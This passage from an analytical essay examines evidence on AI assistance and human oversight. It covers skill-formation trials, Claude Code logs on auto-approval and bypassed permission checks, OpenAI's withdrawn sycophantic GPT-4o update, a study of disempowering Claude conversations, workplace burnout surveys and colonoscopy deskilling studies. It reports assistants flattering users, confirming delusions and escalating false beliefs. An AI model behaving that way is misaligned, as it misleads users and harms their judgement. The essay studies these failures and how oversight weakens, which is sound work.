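However, the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who already understand programming well may be more likely to ask about concepts and to do well on the quiz whatever they ask. The groups are also tiny, and the highest average comes from two people. The random assignment supports the conclusion that access to this assistant reduced learning in this setting, but it doesn't show that asking for explanations protected learning.

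The setting encouraged haste. Shen and Tamkin told the developers to work as fast as they could and paid everyone the same flat fee, so people had little reason to learn Trio beyond doing well on a quiz. An employee who expected to use it for years might take more trouble, or might face a deadline and take less. The quiz followed immediately, so it says nothing about what either group would remember a month later. It also measured the failure to gain a new skill, not deskilling. (The evidence on clinicians' lost skills comes later.)

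In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. They expect agents that write whole programs to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less from the user, but they did not test this.

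Other randomised trials have had different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a test without AI after some had been given access to an assistant. Access raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.

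Although these results are opposite, in both cases, as in Shen and Tamkin's, outcomes varied with how people used the AI. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once it was gone. In the trials with 1,222 people, the harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. The agreement is encouraging, but in each case people had again chosen how to use the AI.

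To test whether the way people use AI makes the difference, researchers also have to assign it at random, for instance by giving some people an assistant that explains but doesn't write code. A few weeks later, they could ask everyone to review an agent's work with planted errors. This would measure whether people had kept the skill needed for supervision, for which a quiz gives only indirect evidence.

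## Usage records: how people supervise agents and what chat assistants learn from approval

Most people in those experiments worked briefly on tasks that a researcher had set. AI companies keep logs of what people do over months with their own code and problems. The logs cover far more people than any experiment, but nobody assigned those people to different conditions, so a change in the numbers can have several explanations.

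### Automatic approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users at different levels of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that trust builds slowly. At the time, the agent required approval for each action by default, so part of the rise may come from people eventually changing a setting they never liked.

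More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops working. Anthropic interprets both increases as a change of strategy. Newcomers approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

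The interruptions are the main evidence for this reading, since someone who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt. But the share of turns interrupted also depends on how many actions each turn contains. Suppose a user interrupts 5% of turns and is equally likely to interrupt after any action. If turns come to contain twice as many actions, the user will interrupt 9.75% of them (1 − 0.95²) without watching any more closely. An increase of about 1.8 times would explain the whole rise from 5% to 9%.

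Longer turns are plausible. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that one instruction led to about 12 actions when the user was an expert at the task and 5 when the user was a novice. Expertise at a task differs from experience with the agent, though the two probably overlap. Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. The user supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough to carry on alone.

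Between August and December 2025, interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff's trust looks warranted, although an AI model judged success from the sessions alone and could not detect faults that surfaced later. But the company interprets more interruptions by its users as a sign of active monitoring, and fewer interventions by its staff as a sign that they needed to intervene less. Both interpretations may be right, but we can't tell from the count alone whether people are paying attention.

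The people who reached 750 sessions were also heavy users, who may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. They averaged about five sessions a day, since the comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out on February 18, 2026. The experiment with paid testers had the same problem, because only some people reached the fiftieth prompt.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

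In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March, gave a figure of 93%. Users reject 39% of plans, the agent's proposals for how it will do a task. This figure is more informative than the approval rate for permission prompts because most commands are harmless.

So people who use Claude Code do refuse things. A plan comes before the work starts and is usually easier to read than a shell command. Rejecting it may just be a way of asking for a better one. Permission prompts can interrupt other work dozens or hundreds of times a day. If the important choices are in the plan, it makes sense for people to focus on it. But a reasonable plan can still lead to a terrible command. For example, a developer who agrees that the agent should clear out old test data has not agreed to let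 it delete a folder that someone else is using.

The analysis of 400,000 sessions fits this division of labour. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

However, making a decision can mean little more than agreeing to a suggestion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) studied 50 professional analysts doing a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour when a judgement call came up, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. Because the choice was random, the favoured option was no better on average than the alternatives. Following the agent may do no harm in any one case if several options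 are reasonable. But an analyst who would have accepted a different option just as readily is supervising the decision only weakly, if at all, and it might still be logged as the analyst's own.

This is consistent with users rejecting 39% of plans. People can be good at spotting a plan that misunderstands what they want but poor at questioning one that settles an open question.

### Permissions that accumulate

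Users can also stop prompts from appearing by creating an allow-rule, a standing permission for the agent to run a certain kind of command without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had created one for shell commands. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed the agent to run programs in a language such as Python. This is nearly as permissive, because the agent can write a program to do almost anything, including delete files. Very few people had only a narrow rule.

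The share with an allow-rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It could have grown this fast without users becoming less cautious. Suppose 2% of the people without a rule create one each week, and nobody ever deletes one. After 34 weeks, half of the users have a rule, and the share is growing by 1 point a week (2% of the remaining half), or 5 points every five weeks. Both the level and the growth match the reported figures, although people's willingness to create a rule stayed the same throughout.

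This calculation ignores newcomers, but it shows how permissions can accumulate even when attitudes stay the same. That matters because someone who wrote a rule for a weekend project may have forgotten it by the time the agent is working on a customer database, much like the imaginary team that left automatic approval on when its agent moved to the real data.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command. Anyone who did this once stays in that count, even if they later stopped. The best measure of current habits is the share of interactive sessions that started with permission checks bypassed altogether, which was 25%. That single figure doesn't show whether the practice was spreading.

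### From users' settings to a new default

These habits then affected the product. Anthropic launched auto mode, an automated substitute for permission prompts, as an option. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the March 24 announcement, called the existing default "purposefully conservative" because the agent asked before every file change and shell command. In an engineering article the next day, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was mainly for people who already skipped the prompts. It said the mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approved every action, and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on critical systems.

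By August, Anthropic was instead asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". In answer, it cited the 97% approval rate, the spread of allow-rules, the bypassed sessions and the experiment on 1,053 testers. It also announced that auto mode would become the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the change took effect on August 14.

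This completes a feedback loop in which frequent prompts led users to loosen their settings, and the tool's maker used those settings as evidence for prompting less. Gusto, a customer that Anthropic describes, went through a similar process. It adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

In less than five months, the standard of comparison had moved from a careful reviewer to an average one. NASA's standard for the O-rings shifted in a similar way, but Anthropic announced its change, published its reasons and still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A default also has to protect users as they actually behave, and few of them review carefully. The comparison with average users therefore seems fair, although the old design helped make them inattentive by prompting them about so many harmless commands.

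Nor did the new default loosen control for everyone. Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow-rules, so someone who had let the agent run any Python program now gets more checking than before. People who used to start with all checks bypassed also gain some protection if they switch. The people who lose a safeguard are those who really did read each prompt, unless they change the setting back. (How well automated approval works as a remedy is a matter for a later section.)

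In an update dated October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. This extended the loop to people who had contributed little to the evidence, since the article's data, as Anthropic notes in the update, are specific to Claude Code. The difference matters because software, as Anthropic had noted in February, is unusually easy to supervise. People can test code before releasing it, whereas in other fields checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it.

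Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, which suggests manual approval for "sensitive work, unfamiliar code". Like the developer who joined the imaginary team in November, someone who starts today may never learn that reading every command was once normal. The option for manual approval is still named "default" in the settings, a trace of the old practice.

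The logs may also influence regulation. In February, Anthropic advised policymakers against requiring users to approve each action, citing the finding that experienced users move away from doing so. It argued that such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

### Lost vigilance or better supervision

People may be approving more because they have stopped paying attention, or because they have found a better way to supervise. One reason to favor the second explanation is that agents produce more than people can practically review in full. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded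 by building tools to monitor the agents. Vorwerck (2026) similarly argues in *Running auto mode in production* that when Anthropic's customers run sessions for hours or in parallel, reviewing each command becomes a bottleneck.

Most actions also seem to be easy to undo. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude and classified only 0.8% as irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and a sensible supervisor would concentrate on those.

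But while the volume shows that the old method has become impractical, it doesn't show that people have replaced it with anything that works. In the same sample, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step is harder in a long task, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither shows that anyone is watching the other 33% of actions on the most complex tasks.

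Better data could separate the two readings, because they lead to different predictions.

| What to measure | If people have lost vigilance | If people supervise in a better way |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions in turns that contain a harmful action | About as common as in other turns | Much more common, and before the damage |
| Automatic approval for actions that people cannot undo | As common as for other actions | Much rarer |
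| Settings after the agent makes a serious mistake | Unchanged | Tighter until the user has reason to trust the agent again |
| Results for the same people as they gain experience | More harm reaches their finished work | No more harm, or less |

The first comparison would help most. If experienced users interrupt 9% of all turns and also 9% of the turns in which the agent is about to do something harmful, their interruptions protect no better than random ones would. If they interrupt 60% of those harmful turns, they are supervising quite well without reading every command.

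Researchers could also treat the change of default as a rough experiment by comparing how the rate of harmful actions changed in two groups of customers. Auto mode became the default on some plans on August 14 but stayed optional for large business customers for a while. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups differ, so it would be better to assign new users at random to one default or the other. Researchers would need Anthropic's data for either study.

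### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Makers of chat assistants can learn from their users more directly, by training the next version on people's ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this contributed to an update that the company had to withdraw within days.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

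During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

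An invented example shows how a modest change of weight can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it has 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer wins whenever the main signal has less than two thirds of the weight, so a company could increase the weight of approval several times with little visible effect before the next increase changed which answer won.

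OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The new model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those required before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. User approval was therefore part of both the training target and the test, so a model that had learned to please people would do well.

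Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and users' approval, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numbers look good.

OpenAI's written principles discouraged sycophancy throughout, but that principle came to carry less weight in training. This makes the episode an unusually literal case of value erosion, except that it happened in one step. The sudden change was probably easier to notice, because people could compare the new assistant with the previous day's version. If OpenAI had made the same change through ten small updates, and users had liked each version slightly more than the last, all ten might have passed the same tests.

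OpenAI writes that people had also begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than a year earlier. A thumbs-up for advice about a quarrel may show only that the advice was pleasant to read, whereas someone who rates code has often run it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

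The account is credible partly because it embarrasses its source, but it gives no figures for how much more the new model flattered people or how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It also leaves open whether a few days of flattery affected anyone's judgement.

### Disempowering conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* looks for such effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Its researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, call a conversation disempowering if it moves a person towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to form accurate beliefs, make authentic value judgements or act on their values, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars does not count as disempowered.

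A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Severe cases include an assistant that confirms a delusion about a government plot, a user who trusts only the assistant's moral guidance, and a user who lets it make decisions in many parts of life. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or expressed regret.

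| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs of actual distortion, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but *Who's in Charge?* points out that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use.

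The assistant rarely made things up outright. More often, it agreed emphatically with something the user already suspected, the user built on the answer, and the next answer went further. Most groups of conversations with potential to distort beliefs escalated in this way, which resembles the loop that Dohnány and colleagues simulated. Conversations about values and actions usually did not escalate, and users returned for another verdict or script. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, and the researchers report phrases such as "it wasn't me".

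The researchers looked for a trend in a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Personal subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change in topics does not explain the whole increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models. However, it took several months, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump.

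*Who's in Charge?* leaves the cause open. It suggests that the share of potentially disempowering conversations could rise without any increase in their number if better models gave users fewer failures to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are potentially disempowering and 400 are complaints about basic failures. If a better model halves the failures, users rate only 800 conversations, and the same 50 make up 6.25% of the total instead of 5%. Users may also have become more willing to discuss private troubles with an assistant they had come to know.

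Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. The same was true where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own, largely because these cases often included expressions of regret. Companies can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but relying on ratings may reward harm that users don't notice. The researchers had no ratings of alternative replies in the same conversations, so they could not show that users would have rated less disempowering replies lower.

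Training on approval would make assistants more disempowering only if the model that scores answers during training also favors disempowering replies, as users' ratings do. The researchers tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and used a standard scoring model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the best. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the average reply. That is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but it also means that ordinary training of this kind would do little to correct the problem.

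### What a company's logs leave out

Almost all of these figures come from the companies whose products they describe, and outsiders cannot recalculate them, though there has been some progress. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each chose their own questions and analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The groups still depended on Anthropic for both the data and the analysis tool.

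Changes in who uses a product can also hide changes in how people use it. Suppose 100 users approve everything automatically in 40% of their sessions. If that share rises to 46% while 100 newcomers join who do so in 20% of theirs, the average across all users drops from 40% to 33%, although nobody has become more careful. Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's Claude Code. The longest stretches for which it worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that the newcomers were one reason for the drop. Following the same people would avoid this problem, but the disempowerment study rated each conversation separately, so it could not show whether anyone's judgement changed from one month to the next.

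Finally, a log starts only when someone begins to use the product, so Claude Code's records cannot show how carefully developers used to read a colleague's code, or how often they pasted a command from a website without understanding it. Records of personal conversations also don't show what a friend would have said. An assistant that calls someone's former partner a narcissist may be doing harm, but friends say such things too, and nobody has counted how often. Cheng and colleagues could compare AI models with people because Reddit readers had already judged the same disputes, but Claude's logs contain no human answers to compare with Claude's.

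## Workplace studies and surveys: workload, exhaustion and lost skill

Researchers have watched people at work and asked them about it to learn what logs don't record, such as why a developer was working at nine in the evening when she approved a command, or how tired she was. In medicine, they have also measured how well doctors perform when the AI is off.

### Extra work that nobody asked for

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025. They observed work on site two days a week and interviewed about forty people in engineering, product, design and operations, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* Ye told Laura Counts in a university interview that they began with no hypothesis about whether AI would reduce work or add to it. Employees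 had broad access to AI tools. They worked faster, did a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, in many cases although nobody had told them to.

Ye describes three forms of this intensification. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled time when they used to pause. They also worked on several things at once. For example, in a passage that Willison quotes, the researchers describe people writing code by hand while an AI system produced another version.

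AI can create a feedback loop in which people produce more, others come to expect the higher output, and that pushes people to take on still more. Suppose an analyst writes ten reports a week, at four hours each. AI cuts the time to three hours, and she uses the time saved to write three more reports, working 39 hours in total. Her manager plans the next quarter around thirteen reports a week. If the reports then get harder and take four hours again, she needs 52 hours to write thirteen. She can work the extra twelve hours, ask for a smaller load than everyone now thinks is normal, or find an easy way to save time, such as checking fewer of the AI's figures.

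While people were prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and new abilities. When they looked back over their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. A researcher who asked only about the last hour could therefore conclude that people endorsed a change in their work that they might not endorse on reflection.

The study is good evidence that this can happen, because Ye observed it directly. But the researchers had no similar company without AI for comparison, and a firm can be busier in December than in April for many reasons. Ye is also careful about the later steps, saying only that a vicious cycle "can form" and that constant switching can impair judgement and increase errors. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) goes further and reports that the heavier workload led to burnout and made the workplace less efficient in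 the long run, which eight months of observation could hardly establish.

Some evidence suggests that the loop has not started in most workplaces. Rogelberg cites a survey of 6,000 senior executives, 90% of whom saw no effect of AI on productivity or employment in their workplaces over the previous three years. In March 2026, Goldman Sachs analysts found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, though they found gains in customer service and software development. Managers cannot get used to higher output if output has not risen. However, neither finding rules out longer or denser workdays, because someone who spends her lunch hour on a report that nobody needs is busier without being more productive. The Berkeley company may be typical of technology firms but not of others.

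### "Brain fry" and the work of overseeing AI

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed a much larger group of 1,488 full-time US workers, all at large companies according to BCG. The researchers defined "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it at some point. These workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. One finance director, after a long session with an AI system, could not tell whether the result made sense and had to leave it until the next day.

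The strain was linked to overseeing AI in particular. People whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting what a model had written, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People with brain fry also reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones (UNLEASH, 2026). Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* defines major errors as those with consequences for safety, outcomes or significant decisions.

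Workers who handed routine or repetitive tasks to AI had burnout scores 15% lower, Search Engine Journal reports, but their mental fatigue was no lower. The researchers measured burnout mainly as emotional exhaustion and distinguished it from the acute strain of overloading attention and memory. Handing off dull work may reduce burnout while leaving people just as tired from reading AI output.

BCG writes that using AI tools "may be causing the mental exhaustion". This hypothesis is reasonable, but a one-time survey cannot test it. Exhaustion may lead people to use AI more, or a demanding job may cause both, as in this invented group of 1,000 workers.

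| | Oversee AI a lot | Exhausted among them | Do not oversee AI a lot | Exhausted among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **500 people in high-pressure jobs** | 300 | 90 (30%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| **500 people in calmer jobs** | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| **Everyone** | 400 | 100 (25%) | 600 | 100 (17%) |

In this example, overseeing AI makes no difference to exhaustion within each kind of job, but the people who oversee AI are 50% more likely to be exhausted overall because more of them have high-pressure jobs. A similar effect is plausible in the real survey. Those most at risk were early adopters who used several tools or oversaw several agents, and Julie Bedard, one of the BCG researchers, says the team began the work after seeing the problem in people regarded as high performers. Researchers can adjust only for the job differences they have measured.

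Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI had caused their exhaustion. Someone who used AI during a difficult quarter and ended it worn out had to decide whether the AI was to blame. The errors are also self-reported, and they could just as easily have caused the exhaustion as resulted from it, since correcting a serious mistake is tiring.

The group with brain fry was also fairly small, with at most about 208 people (14% of 1,488, if all of them used AI). In that group, 34% intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25% of the others. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 percentage points.

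BCG's researchers could compare people only at a single point in time, and Ye and Ranganathan followed people over time without a comparison group. A trial that randomly assigned whole teams and followed them for months could compare groups and track how they change.

It would also need to measure how much people check, because reading an agent's work all day is tiring, and people may be less exhausted because they approve it unread. By December the imaginary software team would probably report little brain fry in a survey. A company trying to reduce brain fry could lower its survey scores without noticing that its staff had stopped reading the agent's work.

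### Delegation and mentoring at Anthropic

Anthropic has studied its own staff twice, about a year apart. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). On average, people said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. This fits what Ye saw at her company, where jobs widened.

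More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, and many described checking Claude's output closely when the stakes were high. But the transcripts show that they were stepping in less. Between February and August 2025, Claude's longest run of actions without human input grew from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. The number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks had become harder.

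One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute. People also said they kept high-level design for themselves, though they called the boundary a "moving target". Design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use in those six months. These figures are shares of use, not amounts, so the rise could partly reflect which teams had adopted the tool.

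Employees had also started taking their questions to Claude first. One estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to it. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came by less often, but said they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees saw no change in how their teams worked together.

So less mentoring does not have to mean less learning. But when a junior developer asks a colleague a question, the colleague also finds out what she doesn't understand. In the imaginary team, a few such conversations might have revealed that the new developer thought her job included approving commands without reading them. If she asked only Claude, her colleagues could miss this even if Claude answered every question well.

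The survey was not anonymous, and everyone in it worked for the company that makes Claude. People with strong feelings about Claude may also have been more likely to reply. These limitations are more reason to doubt the reported productivity gains than the reports of lost skill, which employees had little reason to invent.

### Managing agents as a job

By the time of the October 2026 study by Wilmers and colleagues, supervising agents had become a large part of employees' work. "Meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, had risen from 10% to 22% of their interactive Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This suggests that employees had shifted some of their attention from individual outputs, which they no longer had time to read in full, to the system that produced them.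 The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. Part of the increase came from the company's growth, but technical staff who managed nobody also spent 16% more time in meetings. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything.

Agents spent about 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person, which Anthropic describes as a bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A developer who starts an agent, goes to a meeting and reads the result carefully afterwards leaves it waiting for an hour, and may have done nothing wrong. If managers began to treat this waiting as waste, the easiest way to reduce it would be to read less and answer faster. The company's goal would then have drifted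 from making good software to keeping agents busy. There is no evidence that Anthropic has gone that far, but employees who feel that many agents are waiting for them already face some of that pressure.

The best evidence that the change did no harm is a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, described in a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The adopters added much more code, and colleagues deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people, which counts against the idea that faster work must be careless. However, as the researchers acknowledge, the engineers chose when to adopt agents. People also reverse only the faults they find, and they will find fewer if they read less of the code.

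Engineers' code contributions had also grown fivefold in about six months. If the same share is faulty, each engineer now introduces about five times as many faults, and people have roughly the same number of working hours to catch them.

Since early 2025, junior staff had also fallen from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical departments, and from 27% to 9% of its new technical hires. Their number may still have grown, because the whole company had tripled in size in a year, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a report by the Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻. If the technical departments had only doubled, they would still have a third more junior staff than before, with about six senior colleagues for each one instead of four. But if juniors remain at 9% of hires, the company will depend more and more on other employers to train the people who can judge an agent's work.

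### Do people lose skills they already have?

The engineers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 had different views of what was happening to their skills. One said they were "for sure atrophying" as a software engineer but thought the skills could come back if needed. Another worried less about writing code unaided than about being able to supervise Claude safely, a problem Bainbridge had described in factories. Some deliberately did tasks without Claude to stay sharp. Interviews cannot show who was right, because people are poor judges of skills they no longer use.

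Medicine has better measurements. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The study looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The review's search found no other study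 with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way.

The researchers compared two periods and did not assign AI at random, so something other than the use of AI may have changed between the periods. The review mentions trends over time, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients. A different mix is an obvious possibility, because once the software was in routine use, the patients examined without it may have been unusual.

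A change in the mix of patients could easily explain part of the fall in adenoma detection, but only a drastic change could explain all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors find adenomas in 41% of high-risk patients and 20% of the rest. If 40% of patients are high-risk, the overall rate is 28.4%. For the rate to fall to 22.4% with no loss of skill, the high-risk share would have to drop to about 11%. The association also remained after the researchers made statistical adjustments, though they could adjust only for differences they had recorded.

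### A trial that found no lost skill

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across, a measure related to the adenoma rate but less well validated.

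| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6 experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **7 inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate after it was removed looks higher than at the start, but three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations in that phase, and the gain disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. Overall, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36% to 28% over the trial, and another's rose from 14% to 28%. The Polish study had only 19 doctors, so a poor three months for a few of them could also have affected the total.

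The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. A true fall of 3 or 4 points would be consistent with both studies, allowing for their different measures.

The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during the period of the examinations being measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively in the next examination, then start searching properly again after a few weeks without help. This would be practice drift more than deskilling, because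 the doctor would still have the ability.

The distinction would not matter to a patient examined on the day the software broke down. A hospital that uses AI every day and loses it for an afternoon is in the Polish situation, not the Norwegian one. A short dip might also not show in the Norwegian averages, because most doctors did dozens of examinations in the last phase. Comparing each doctor's first twenty examinations in that phase with the rest would show whether the doctors needed time to recover.

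The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the software. It did not raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. The trial is therefore better evidence that exposure to AI does no lasting harm than that relying on it is harmless.

Other research is consistent with the Norwegian trial. Okumura and colleagues, whom Pedersen and colleagues cite, followed doctors for three years after the software was introduced and found that detection without it did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But doctors also improve with practice, and three more years of it could have hidden some harm from the AI.

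*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who first learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had learned conventionally. The study covered only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for much of the difference.

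## Company histories: safety commitments and accepted risks under competition

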